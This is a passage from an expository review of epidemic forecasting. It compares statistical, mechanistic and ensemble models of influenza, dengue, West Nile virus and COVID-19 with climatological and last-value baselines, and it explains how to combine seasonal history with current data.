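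The comparison is slightly uneven. The researchers chose the best three statistical models from 14 candidates but the best three compartmental models from only seven, which favours the statistical group. Columbia's models had a different advantage. They used Google searches to estimate illness in the most recent week, which gave them more recent information than the official figures, so the researchers did not count their one-week forecasts as mechanistic. The compartmental score for one week ahead therefore comes from a single model, built at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which adds a statistical correction to an SIR model. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two such groups has no practical meaning.

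Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) made a more controlled comparison in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*. One group at Columbia produced mechanistic, statistical and combined forecasts for the 2016–17 season from the same data, so differences between teams in experience or access to information could not affect the result.

The mechanistic method ran 300 copies of a compartmental model, each with different assumptions about how contagious influenza was, how long infections lasted and how quickly immunity faded. When a new weekly figure arrived, an algorithm from weather forecasting adjusted all the copies towards it. The group then ran them forward to the end of the season. The model included no climatology of influenza, but transmission in it depended on a climatology of humidity. The group used the average humidity for each day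 of the year over 24 years because this gave better forecasts than the observed humidity.

The statistical method combined two ways of finding past seasons similar to the current one. The first weighted each past season by how well it matched the last six weeks, then averaged what happened next in those seasons. If two past seasons had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and went on to reach 4% and 5%, the forecast would be 4.4%. The second used only the three closest matches from the same region. Both rely on seasonal history, as a climatological baseline does, but they change the weights as new data arrive.

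A combination of six mechanistic and two statistical models was more accurate overall than either type alone. Kandula and colleagues expected this because a statistical model's advantage tends to be smaller in less typical seasons. Forecasters do not know in advance how typical a season will be, so it makes sense to use both.

Some regions had such large outbreaks that season that the mechanistic simulations ran out of susceptible people while real cases were still rising, and the group had to add more by hand. The group also adjusted the statistical and combined forecasts because their ranges were unrealistically wide. These manual changes improved the forecasts, so the scores of the forecasts submitted during the season partly reflect the group's judgement.

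*Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* describes a larger ensemble of 21 models, with weights based on their accuracy in earlier seasons. In the 2017–18 season, one of the most severe in 15 years, the ensemble beat each of its component models on average and came second in CDC's challenge. It also did better than CDC's simple average of all submitted models.

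### Hospital admissions and the last-value baseline

When FluSight resumed after the pandemic interruption, teams forecast hospital admissions, for which there was almost no seasonal history. The published totals of six models out of 23 and 12 out of 18 that beat the last-value baseline include the hub's own ensemble among the winners and the baseline itself among the models. Without those two entries, the results are:

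| Season | Teams' models | Models that beat the last-value baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 21 | 5 |
| 2022–23 | 16 | 11 |
| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 |

The 2023–24 figures come from CDC, which scored the models on the log scale, whereas those for the earlier seasons use raw counts.

These figures don't show whether the models outperform a baseline built from past seasons. At long horizons in a season with ordinary timing, that baseline can be harder to beat than one that repeats the last observed value.

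In the first two seasons, a seasonal baseline would probably have been easier to beat than the last-value baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes a first season with two waves, the second of which lasted into June. In the next season, weekly admissions peaked in early December and had fallen by almost 90% by the end of January. A baseline with a normal midwinter peak would have been wrong in both years. Many of the 16 models that did worse than the last-value baseline in 2021–22 might therefore have beaten a seasonal one.

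By contrast, the timing and intensity of the 2023–24 season were within the range of seasons before COVID-19, according to CDC. A climatological baseline with a long enough record could have been much more competitive that winter, so some of the 19 models that beat the last-value baseline might not have beaten the climatological one.

The evaluations allow a comparison of model types, but they include very few mechanistic models. In 2021–22, the hub labelled three models as mechanistic, one of which was also statistical. Only one of the three beat the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.83. In 2022–23, two of three beat it, with 0.61 and 0.70, and the third, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, had the worst score of any model on the scale of counts. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, which simulates transmission with compartments, scored 0.61 and was the most accurate model of that season, but it had been slightly worse than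 the baseline a year earlier, at 1.02. The best statistical model, CMU-TimeSeries, was more consistent, with 0.74 and 0.67.

### Seasonal history in the severe 2024–25 season

Delphi's 2024–25 evaluation includes two purely climatological models for forecasting hospital admissions, one built from each state's own history and the other from pooled rates. Delphi scored them on the same weeks as its other models and a selection of models from other teams. The forecasts ran from November 20, 2024 to May 14, 2025.

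Both climatological models did appreciably worse than most of the others. So did FluSight's last-value baseline and a model that extended the trend of the latest four weeks. The most accurate model was PSI-PROF, from Predictive Science, with an average WIS of 113. Delphi's best models scored between 124 and 132.

The climatological models scored poorly at every horizon, but their scores changed little as the horizon increased, while the other models' scores got worse. The same pattern appeared in 2015–16, but this time the climatological models were so inaccurate that the other models did not fall behind them at any of the hub's horizons.

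The test was unusually hard for forecasts based on seasonal history. Shemetov and Weber explain that Delphi had only two usable past seasons and that the new one was much more severe than either. In 2015–16, the historical average drew on 17 seasons, and influenza activity was low, peaking at 3.6% of visits compared with 6.0% the year before. Together, the two results suggest that the length of the record and the severity of the season matter a great deal, but the target and score also changed, so these effects cannot be isolated.

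The averages for 2024–25 also depend heavily on a few forecasts. The standard deviation of a model's WIS was often larger than its mean, so a few large errors could change the order of models with similar scores. For this reason, Delphi advises against drawing many conclusions from the overall scores. The poor results of the climatological models are more convincing because they recur in each phase of the season and at each horizon.

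In 2025–26, Delphi began to follow a climatological model more routinely. Its score report plots CMU-climate_baseline, which averages local and pooled quantiles, next to the FluSight models, using eight-week moving averages. It also shows WIS in admissions and per capita, along with coverage, so readers can compare a model with seasonal history as well as with the last value at different points in the season.

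### Early season, peak and decline

A score for a whole season can hide low skill in the weeks when a forecast would have been most useful. In 2015–16, the models' short-term skill was highest at the beginning and end of the season, when few people were ill and the figures hardly changed, and lowest around the peak. It also dropped sharply around week 50 and week 10, when the national curve changed direction.

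Influenza-like illness typically rises and then dips between week 50 and week 1, partly because people make fewer routine visits to the doctor during the holidays, which raises the share of visits that are for illness. McGowan and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones at all four horizons in these weeks. Mechanistic models don't reproduce this holiday pattern, which is visible in data from past seasons, unless their builders include it.

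Forecasts of the peak became much better than seasonal history only late in the season. Reich and colleagues scored these forecasts until illness fell below its seasonal threshold, well after the peak. By then a model could often identify the peak week from current data, while the historical baseline's probabilities had not changed. One week before the peak, only three of the 22 models gave an average probability of 0.3 or more to a three-week range around the correct peak week, compared with 14 in the peak week. Only one model gave the correct range for the peak's height a probability above 0.3 before the peak arrived.

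The best seasonal score in the study was 0.36, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. Part of this advantage, which appears larger than the one for weekly forecasts, comes from these late weeks. For a hospital that wants to know in December how bad January will be, a model's advantage over the baseline was smaller than the season's averages imply.

Forecasts of hospital admissions had similar problems when admissions changed rapidly. In the FluSight ensemble's worst week, in November 2022, when admissions were rising steeply, its 95% intervals for one week ahead contained only 29% of outcomes. At four weeks ahead, its lowest weekly coverage was 15%. Between October and January, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. That model, from a team at Lehigh University, relied on human judgement and missed too many weeks to qualify for the full evaluation. A year later,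 the ensemble's coverage was lowest in the week when admissions peaked, and its 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the decline in January.

For 2024–25, Delphi divided each state's season into three phases. The peak phase ran from the first to the last week in which admissions were at least half of their seasonal maximum. Every model's average WIS was about twice as high in this phase as before or after it, and almost no model's forecasts were close to the outcome. Most models predicted the downturn far too early.

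The climatological models were clearly worse than most others in all three phases. A blend of seasonal history with the recent trend was competitive while admissions were rising but fell behind later, probably because the season was higher and longer than the two before it. Most models made more small errors and fewer medium-sized ones as admissions declined than during the rise, but their worst errors were larger. Extending the recent trend was especially erratic from the peak onwards, usually close but sometimes wrong by a very large amount.

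### Ten years of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers six seasons of forecasts of influenza-like illness and four of hospital admissions. Hines and colleagues scored the illness forecasts with the skill measure and the admission forecasts with relative WIS on the log scale, so the two sets of scores are on different scales. The skill measure needs no baseline, and FluSight's own evaluations use the last value as the baseline for relative WIS, so neither measure alone shows how a model compares with seasonal history.

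No type of model was consistently the best. In the seasons when teams forecast influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models. In the seasons when they forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference. Ensembles did better overall in both periods, and CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and this association was statistically significant in four seasons.

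The statistical models may have lost their advantage for several reasons. Visits for influenza-like illness include people with other infections and vary with holidays and care-seeking habits. Reich and colleagues suggest that such data put a model of influenza transmission at a disadvantage. Hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza measure more directly what a mechanistic model simulates. The new data also provided a much shorter history for training statistical models, and three of the four seasons were unusual in their timing or severity. If Kandula and colleagues are right that statistical models do best in typical seasons, such seasons would have reduced their advantage even with the old data.

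A difference may also remain but be hard to detect. Hines and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which compares how two groups place in a ranking. With three mechanistic models and 12 others, each counted once, the mechanistic models would have to rank higher in at least 32 of the 36 possible pairings for their advantage to be significant at the usual 5% level. A test on a single season with that few models would usually miss a moderate advantage for either type.

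In 2015–16, the seven models from returning teams were significantly more accurate than the seven from newcomers. McGowan and colleagues suggested that teams may improve as they learn from earlier seasons, or that teams with poor results may drop out. The 22 models in the seven-season study came from some of the most experienced teams in the country, so the share that beat the historical baseline is probably higher than it would be among typical new models.

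## Results for dengue, West Nile virus and COVID-19

Dengue, West Nile virus and COVID-19 are harder to forecast with a climatological baseline than influenza, which returns every winter, usually at a broadly similar size. Dengue has a regular season, but one year can have 25 times as many cases as another. Most US counties have no severe West Nile cases in a typical year. COVID-19 has a weak seasonal pattern and few usable past seasons. There is also less evidence than for influenza, because several forecasting projects for these diseases did not include a forecast based purely on seasonal history.

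### Dengue in Mexico

Dengue is a viral disease that mosquitoes spread in tropical and subtropical regions. Mosquitoes depend on warmth and rain, so cases tend to rise at about the same time each year. The number of cases is much less predictable. Mexico, for example, reported more than 50,000 cases in 1997 and fewer than 2,000 in 2000.

*Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016) compared 39 models of monthly dengue cases in Mexico as a whole and in 17 of its states. The researchers fitted the models to data from 1985 to 1989, then forecast one to six months ahead from every month between 1990 and 2007, adding each new month of data as it became available. This gave 216 forecasts at each horizon. They scored only point forecasts, so the comparison measures the accuracy of a seasonal forecast's central estimate but not of its range.

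One of the models, a single-number version of a climatological baseline, predicted the average for the same calendar month in all past years. It was more accurate than the average of all months but accounted for only about 24% of the variation in national incidence. Most of the rest came from differences between years, which a calendar-month average cannot predict.

Twelve models used temperature, rainfall or humidity from earlier months instead of the calendar, and none did better than the monthly average. The best used the temperature from four months earlier. Weather is seasonal enough that a monthly average already includes most of the information such simple models can get from it.

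One month ahead, a model that used only the previous month's dengue cases was much more accurate than the monthly average. Two months ahead, it was less accurate nationally, but in the states it kept its advantage for up to three months. Seasonal history therefore took longer to become the better predictor than in the influenza example with a weekly correlation of 0.8, where the two methods were equally accurate after about three weeks. Part of the reason is that the dengue model's forecasts moved back towards the long-run average as the horizon lengthened, which makes it a stronger baseline than repeating the latest count.

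The best models started from cases in the same month of the previous year and adjusted for how far recent cases were above or below their level a year earlier. They also included a correction that a climatological baseline lacks. In every state, an increase from one year to the next led the model to forecast a decrease the year after. For example, if July cases doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 and the model reverses half of that increase on a log scale, its forecast for the next July is 2,000 / √2, or about 1,400. A monthly average does not depend on the order of past seasons, so its forecast would be the same if the 2,000 cases had come first.

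Johansson and colleagues attribute this pattern to immunity, since a large outbreak leaves fewer people susceptible for a while. A climatological baseline misses this effect because it treats past seasons as interchangeable.

Adding weather data to the combined models made little difference. In a final test on 2008 to 2012, the researchers compared a single model for all states, which used no weather data, with models chosen separately for each state, about half of which did. The locally chosen models were better in most places one or two months ahead, but the common model was on average more than 4% more accurate three to six months ahead. Both often underestimated the 2010 epidemic. From three months ahead, the 95% intervals for the peak season generally ran from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever reported. Intervals that wide may have the right coverage, but they would not help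 a health ministry decide how much mosquito control to pay for.

The models' accuracy improved with more years of training data, but levelled off at about 12 years. Although these models also used recent cases, the result suggests that two or three seasons of data are far too few for a disease this variable.

### Dengue in Iquitos and San Juan

In 2015, several US government agencies launched a dengue forecasting challenge that asked for probabilities instead of single numbers. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 16 teams and two cities, Iquitos in Peru and San Juan in Puerto Rico. The teams forecast three features of each season: the week of the peak, the number of cases in that week, and the total number of cases for the season. They made a new forecast every four weeks, 13 times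 a season, so the lead time shrank from several months to nothing. The challenge covered eight seasons, from 2005–06 to 2012–13, and kept the last four for testing.

The organisers used the logarithmic score, with 52 bins for the peak week and 11 for each of the other targets. They added two reference forecasts: one that gave every bin the same probability, and a seasonal autoregressive model much like the best ones for Mexico. Neither was a climatological baseline, since the first ignored past data and the second used the latest cases as well as past seasons.

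The published figures still give an upper limit on how well such a baseline could have scored. A forecast that is the same every season gets its best average score when its probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. That score is the negative of the entropy, which measures how widely the outcomes are spread across the bins. Johansson and colleagues report the entropy for each target.

| Target | Equal probabilities | Best unchanging forecast, Iquitos | Best unchanging forecast, San Juan |
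|---|---|---|---|
| Peak week | −3.95 | −1.28 | −2.08 |
| Cases in peak week | −2.40 | −1.75 | −1.73 |
| Season total | −2.40 | −1.28 | −1.39 |

A forecaster could reach these limits only by knowing in advance how the outcomes would be distributed. The limit of −2.08 for San Juan's peak week is the logarithm of 1/8, which means that the eight seasons peaked in eight different weeks. A real baseline would have spread its probability over more weeks. If it had covered 16 weeks evenly and every peak had fallen within them, it would have scored −2.77, still far above the score for equal probabilities. Seasonal history was less useful for forecasting the number of cases in the peak week. Even the best unchanging forecast would typically have given the correct bin a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for equal probabilities.

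Many teams did worse than assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes in the first 24 weeks of the season, when a forecast would have been most useful for planning. The average of all the forecasts was the only forecast to beat equal probabilities on every target. The seasonal autoregressive model, with only four or five parameters, forecast the peak week best and had the best overall calibration, but many teams beat it on the size of the peak and the season total.

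Teams that used mechanistic models scored 0.65 lower on average than teams that used purely statistical methods, after adjusting for the season, the city and the week of the forecast, so they typically gave the correct outcome about half as much probability. The comparison is rough because the mechanistic group included ensembles with only one mechanistic component. Johansson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to estimate well with standard statistical software than with a custom-built transmission model. Teams that used climate data also scored slightly lower than those that did not.

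Forecasts were worst for the largest epidemics. When a season's peak was one standard deviation higher, the models typically assigned about a third less probability to the correct outcome. In San Juan, where teams had 19 seasons of training data, the worst season on record had 6,690 cases, while a quiet one could have a few hundred. *Weekly dengue forecasts in Iquitos, Peru; San Juan, Puerto Rico; and Singapore* describes a similar problem with an autoregressive model for Iquitos. Its forecasts rose in the usual season and fell afterwards, but they hardly differed from year to year, so they did not show whether an epidemic would be large or small.

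### Dengue in Singapore and Brazil

Models can beat a seasonal baseline more easily when they have better information about the size of an epidemic. *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore* tests a model that combines climate data with information on which of the four types of dengue virus are circulating. A change in the dominant type can start a large outbreak because many people have no immunity to the new one. From 2009 to 2022, the model's forecasts eight weeks ahead were 32% more skilful than a seasonal baseline. However, it first overestimated and then underestimated the peaks of late 2015 and 2016.

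This is a stronger result for climate data than the one from Mexico, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Mexican study added weather to models that already used recent cases and several past seasons. The model for Singapore was compared with seasonal history alone, and it also included the virus types. Singapore is also close to the equator and has no cold season, so the time of year is probably less useful for predicting the weather there than in most of Mexico.

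Brazil has run the largest recent dengue forecasting challenges, but their published results are of limited help in judging forecasts based on seasonal history. In the 2024 round, six teams forecast ten test cases from two years and five states, according to Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute. *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks*, a summary by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, one of the participants, reports that no model was consistently best across regions and seasons.

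*Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) lists 15 eligible models for the larger 2025 round: five based on machine learning, four Bayesian, three autoregressive and three mechanistic. The organisers added up each model's weekly WIS and divided it by the total number of cases, so that large and small states would be comparable. They then built an ensemble from the five models that had done best in two earlier test periods, and in 2025 it was 12% more accurate on average than the best single model. Because none of the 15 models was a climatological baseline, readers cannot tell from these scores how much better the best models were than past seasons' quantiles.

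A separate Brazilian model is closer to a climatological baseline. *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* uses past case counts to forecast cases over the next 52 weeks in each of 118 health districts. It divides the forecast distribution into four bands at the 50%, 75% and 90% levels, ranging from typical to exceptionally high, much like the zones of an endemic channel.

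For the 2024–25 season, these three levels were about 1.5 million, 2.2 million and 3.8 million cases nationwide. They were much higher than in either of the previous two seasons, mainly because the model now included the record epidemic of 2023–24. The Mexican results suggest that a large dengue epidemic often makes the next year's smaller, so a forecast based on history may raise its median just when cases are about to fall. A new dominant virus type could instead make the next epidemic larger, and past case counts alone do not distinguish the two situations.

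### Annual forecasts of West Nile virus

West Nile virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes, and people catch it from mosquito bites. Fewer than 1% of infected people develop neuroinvasive disease, such as meningitis or encephalitis, but health departments record these severe cases more consistently than mild ones. CDC therefore made neuroinvasive cases the target of two forecasting challenges, in 2020 and 2022.

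Both challenges asked for the total number of cases in each US county over a calendar year, so the results are not directly comparable with those of weekly forecasts. A season that comes a month late can still produce the same annual total. The latest observation is also a year old when teams first submit, rather than a week or two old. Both differences favour forecasts based on past years. The closest equivalent of a climatological baseline is a forecast based on the county's past annual totals.

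Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge to assess skill of West Nile*, built such a forecast for the 2020 challenge. Instead of taking quantiles directly from each county's past totals, they fitted a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. For a hypothetical county with no cases in eight of ten years, one case in one year and four in another, a negative binomial with the same mean and variance gives roughly a three-quarters chance of no cases next year and about a 1% chance of more than five. The fitted distribution thus gives some probability to totals above the worst year on record, which raw quantiles cannot do.

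Fifteen teams gave probabilities for 15 bins, from zero cases to more than 200. Their first forecasts were due at the end of April, before the usual July to October season, and they could update them until the end of July. Only one team finished above the county-history model. Its average log score was 0.007 higher, equivalent to giving the correct bin 0.7% more probability, which could easily be due to chance. The county-history model ranked in the top five and beat the average of all the forecasts at all four deadlines. Only two teams used mechanistic elements, so the models it outperformed were mainly elaborate statistical ones.

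The many zero counts explain part of this result. In 2020, 181 of the 3,108 counties reported any cases, so the correct answer was zero in 94% of them. Forecasting zero everywhere with complete certainty would still have scored poorly, averaging −0.58, because the organisers gave −10 to each county where the forecast was wrong. Giving every county an 88% chance of no cases, the national average over the years, would have averaged −0.24 on the simpler question of whether a county would have any cases. The average of all the teams' forecasts scored −0.25 on the full question. Most of the available score therefore came from getting the general frequency of zeros right, which left little room for a better model to stand out.

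A county's case history also shows where cases are likely, and it already reflects the local mosquitoes, birds and climate. Holcomb and colleagues give this as the reason that adding data on those factors brought so little improvement.

The second challenge allows a rough estimate of how much this local information helps. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* (Harp, Holcomb and colleagues, 2025) scored forecasts from eight teams, this time expressed as 23 quantiles, using the WIS on the log scale. The evaluation included two forecasts based on historical data, one fitted to each county separately and one fitted to all counties together.

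| Forecast for 2022 | Average WIS (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Median of all forecasts except the one fitted to all counties together | 0.058 |
| Each county's own history | 0.059 |
| Three best teams | 0.059 each |
| Other five teams | 0.061 to 0.126 |
| One distribution for all counties | 0.088 |

Using each county's own history instead of a single national distribution reduced the error by a third. The further methods used by the teams and the ensemble reduced it by less than 2%. The ensemble's small advantage over the county-history model was statistically significant, unlike any team's advantage in 2020. But the test compared counties within a single year, so the ensemble's advantage may not hold in other years.

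The scores for counties with many cases suggest that zeros are not the whole explanation. Harp and colleagues looked separately at 49 counties that together account for about half of all past cases. The ensemble had the best score there too, but its score was not significantly different from those of the county-history model and five of the teams. With only 49 counties, the test could have missed a real difference.

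History was much less useful for predicting how bad the year would be. The county medians in the ensemble forecast added up to 425 cases nationally, while the actual total was 826. Medians of skewed distributions do not add up the way averages do. A county with a 30% chance of a single case has a median of zero, so the medians of 100 such counties add up to zero, although about 30 cases are expected. But counts were also above the ensemble's median in more counties than they were below it. On average, underprediction accounted for 53% of the models' WIS and overprediction for 11%, with the width of the intervals making up the rest.

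The clearest failure of forecasting from past data came in 2021, between the two challenges. Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, had 956 severe cases that year, nearly five times its previous record and more than 20 times its usual number. A forecast based on the county's past totals would have given such a year almost no probability. Forecasts of this kind have a similar problem, on a smaller scale, in counties with no past cases. In 2022, 13 of the 1,054 counties that had never reported a case had their first.

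Models that used climate or population data scored better than models without them in the 2020 challenge, but worse in the 2022 challenge. With so few models, each different in several ways, one badly calibrated entry can make a whole type of data look harmful. Among the 49 high-case counties, models that used data on mosquitoes or birds did better than the others, which is at least biologically plausible.

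### Weekly forecasts of West Nile virus in Maricopa County

Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, tested mechanistic models at much shorter horizons, one and two weeks ahead. They used 15 years of weekly data from Maricopa County, including the 2021 outbreak. They built four versions of a compartmental model of mosquitoes and people, with or without birds and with or without the effects of weather on mosquito numbers. They adjusted many copies of the model to each week's data, much as the Columbia group did for influenza.

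The study's "historical baseline" is actually a last-value baseline of the type FluSight uses. The table shows the study's median log-scale results converted to ordinary relative WIS.

| Model includes | Human cases | Number of mosquitoes | Infection rate in mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and weather | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Birds only | 0.34 to 0.39 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Weather only | 0.34 to 0.39 | 0.89 | 9.4 |
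| Neither | 0.34 to 0.39 | 1.12 | 17 |

All four versions of the model forecast human cases far better than the last-value baseline. Three beat it at both horizons in every year, and the fourth beat it in 28 of 30 comparisons. Weather data improved forecasts of mosquito numbers. Including birds greatly improved forecasts of infection in mosquitoes, but even the best version was less accurate than the baseline at forecasting infection.

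The advantage for human cases is less impressive than it looks, because the target was the cumulative number of cases since the start of the year, which never falls. If a county has had 40 cases so far and is recording eight new ones a week, a last-value baseline has a median forecast of 40, or no new cases. Because its steps are symmetrical, nearly half of its probability falls on totals below 40, which are impossible. Almost any model that lets the total rise would do better in the middle of the season.

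The monthly results also suggest that the baseline was too weak for this target. The full model was worse than the last-value baseline in February, with a relative WIS of 1.9, and had its greatest advantage in December, with 0.10. By December the outbreak is usually over and the total has almost stopped rising, so the last value should be an excellent forecast. The baseline probably scored worse than the model because its range still reflected the large weekly changes of late summer.

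Oshinubi and colleagues also gave the two model versions with weather effects the actual temperature and rainfall for the forecast weeks, which a real forecaster would have to predict. This advantage cannot explain the result for human cases, since the versions without weather effects did just as well, but it may have improved the forecasts of mosquito numbers.

Oshinubi and colleagues contrast their success with the CDC challenges and suggest that annual totals may hide patterns that models can predict within a season. This is plausible, because a forecast made as cases rise in August can use data that were unavailable in April. But the comparison does not establish it, because the baseline differed as well as the forecast horizon. The challenges compared models with each county's history, while the Maricopa County study used a last-value baseline that was poorly suited to the target. A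 climatological baseline built from the same weekly data would have been a useful third forecast. It would have predicted new cases in late summer and few in December, but it would have failed badly in 2021.

### COVID-19 before it had past seasons

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody could build a climatological baseline because there were no data from earlier seasons. Comparisons from that year therefore evaluate mechanistic models only against other methods that relied on recent data.

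Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, compared two renewal-equation models with three statistical models in six large US states. Every week from March 2020 to March 2021, they fitted each model to the latest two months of data and forecast the next two weeks. The statistical models were at least as accurate overall and better at capturing how much cases fluctuated. The word "seasonal" in one statistical model's name refers to a weekly cycle, which arises because laboratories and health departments report fewer cases on some days than on others.

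The researchers tried several settings for each model and used the one with the best overall score on the same data. They also used case counts that included later corrections. Both choices make the models look better than they would have been at the time, though neither obviously favours one type. Knowledge of how the disease spreads gave the mechanistic models no advantage in two-week forecasts, even for a new disease with no past seasons for a statistical model to learn from.

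### COVID-19 in the winter of 2024–25

By late 2024, forecasters had two usable past winters of data on COVID-19 hospital admissions, and the Delphi group used them in its first forecasts of the season. The group's main entry in the COVID-19 hub is CMU-TimeSeries, a separate model from CMU-climate_baseline. According to Shemetov and Weber, CMU-TimeSeries did significantly worse than other models over the season, in large part because of its first week of forecasts.

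On November 21, 2024, the model was a simple average of three components: Delphi's local climatological model, its pooled climatological model, and its extension of the trend from the latest four weeks. Seasonal history therefore had two thirds of the weight. If a state's admissions were steady at 60 a week and the two climatological components forecast 300 and 240, the average would be 200, more than three times the current level.

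This is essentially what happened in states without a clear winter wave, including California, Florida and Texas, where the model greatly overestimated admissions. Shemetov and Weber partly attribute this to a late-summer wave. They do not explain the connection, but people infected in August would have had some immunity in December. If that is the reason, the climatological components had the same flaw as a monthly average for dengue, which also does not account for how many people the last outbreak left susceptible.

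If a model's error in one of 26 weeks is ten times its usual error, its average error for the season rises by 35%. Delphi replaced the simple average a week later with a weighted combination of seasonal history and the recent trend, so the score for the whole season mostly reflects methods other than the simple average.

Having only two past seasons made the mistake more likely, because both had winter waves in many states. But the short record does not fully explain it. Delphi also had only two usable influenza seasons, and the influenza forecasts it submitted on the same day used the same three components with equal weights. It reports no comparable failure in the first week for influenza. The main difference was that influenza admissions rose that winter, as they normally do, while COVID-19 admissions in many states did not.

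A longer record would help less with COVID-19 than with influenza. If large waves can come in summer or winter, past Januaries will eventually include both high and low counts. A climatological baseline built from them will have good coverage, but its range will be so wide that it is hardly more informative than a forecast that ignores the time of year.

Delphi also had to allow for states without a distinct season when it scored the forecasts, so it added a fourth category, "flat", to the three phases it used for influenza. A state was classed as flat if its peak phase took up more than 60% of the season.

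Delphi's influenza model kept a component based partly on climatology until the end of the season. But from February 19, 2025, its COVID-19 model had no such component, except in states without data on emergency department visits.

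## Combining seasonal history with current data

The simplest way to combine seasonal history with current data is to add part of the current anomaly to the usual value for the target week.

### Adding part of the anomaly

If a state has more admissions than usual today, it will probably still have more than usual in three weeks, but the difference is likely to be smaller. The combined forecast is therefore

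forecast = usual value in the target week + r(h) × today's anomaly

where r(h) is the correlation between anomalies h weeks apart. In the example state, the latest count of 400 is for week 1, in which past seasons averaged 304 admissions, so today's anomaly is 96. Week 4 averaged 291. With a weekly correlation of 0.8, the correlation over three weeks is 0.51, and the forecast is 291 + 0.51 × 96, or 340. Climatology alone would give 291, and the last value 400.

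To see why r(h) is the best weight, suppose that the forecaster adds some other share b of the anomaly. If s² is the variance of the anomalies, the mean squared error is

s² × (1 − r(h)²) + s² × (b − r(h))²

The part of the error that depends on b is zero when b equals r(h), which leaves s²(1 − r(h)²). Climatology alone corresponds to b = 0. The last value alone corresponds to b = 1 if the forecaster adjusts it for the usual seasonal change, and its error is larger without that adjustment. A forecaster who knows r(h) and the usual values will therefore do at least as well on average with the combination as with either source alone.

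In 1992, Murphy proposed a linear combination of climatology and persistence as a standard of reference for weather forecasts. The table adds this combination to the earlier comparison of squared errors. The errors are again multiples of s², assuming a weekly correlation of 0.8 and no seasonal change.

| Weeks after the last observation | Climatology | Last value | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
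| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 |

Combining seasonal history with the latest count helps most near the horizon at which seasonal history becomes the better predictor of the two. At three weeks, the combination's squared error is 24% lower than that of the better single source, compared with 10% lower at one week. The combined forecast also has a narrower range than climatology, but this advantage shrinks quickly at longer horizons. Its typical error is 60% of climatology's at one week, 86% at three weeks and 91% at four.

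Climate forecasters have used this formula for sea surface temperature outside the tropics. Barnston (2010) describes forecasts that add the previous month's anomaly to climatology and shrink it by a factor of e, about 2.7, every three months. An anomaly of 1°C therefore contributes 0.72°C after one month and 0.37°C after three. In the influenza example, where anomalies have a weekly correlation of 0.8, they fade almost three times as fast, so current data are useful for a shorter time.

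### Where the formula can fail

A moderate error in the weight does little harm. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecaster uses 0.7, the squared error rises from 0.75 to 0.79. Getting the sign wrong is much more serious, and this can happen when an early peak reverses the correlation. If the true correlation is −0.2 and the forecaster uses 0.5, the squared error is 1.45, compared with 1 if the forecaster had ignored the current season.

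A short record causes a different problem. When the forecaster estimates the usual values from n past seasons, the combination's squared error grows by a factor of 1 + 1/n. With four seasons, the error at one week is 0.36 × 1.25, or 0.45, which is worse than the last value's 0.40. If the usual value does not change between the two weeks, the last value is more accurate than the combination whenever

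r(h) > (n − 1) / (n + 1)

This threshold is 0.33 for two seasons, 0.60 for four and 0.89 for 17. With two seasons of data, adding seasonal history can therefore make one-week forecasts worse, unless the season usually changes a lot within a week.

The formula also assumes that an anomaly has the same typical size throughout the season. During the early rise of an epidemic, ratios work better than differences:

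forecast = usual value in the target week × (today's count / today's usual value)^r(h)

In the earlier example of a season that runs two weeks early, a state has 200 admissions now instead of the usual 100, and will have 566 in three weeks instead of 283. With a correlation of 1, adding the current anomaly of 100 to the usual 283 gives 383, while multiplying 283 by the current ratio of 2 gives the correct 566. Multiplication fails after the peak, though, because an early season can quickly fall from twice the usual level to below it.

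### Blending history with the recent trend

Neither version of the formula uses the recent trend in admissions. ENSO–CLIPER, a model for forecasting El Niño (the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), does use recent trends. Lloyd-Hughes (2004) describes it as the best linear combination of persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology. Knaff and Landsea developed it in 1997 as a "no skill" control that more sophisticated models had to beat. Epidemic forecasting hubs set a lower standard when their baseline uses only the last value.

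The Delphi group's climate_linear is the closest equivalent for influenza and COVID-19. It combines climatological quantiles with a straight line through the latest four weeks. Shemetov and Weber calculate the weights by multiplying a number that depends on the horizon by one that depends on the quantile.

There are good reasons to vary the weights by both horizon and quantile. With a weekly correlation of 0.8, the anomaly formula implies a weight for history of 0.20 at one week and 0.59 at four. The simple average that Delphi submitted in the first week of the 2024–25 season gave history a weight of 0.67 at every horizon, which is far too much for the nearest weeks. As for quantiles, four recent counts can indicate where admissions are heading, but they contain little information about extreme outcomes, and past seasons may contain more.

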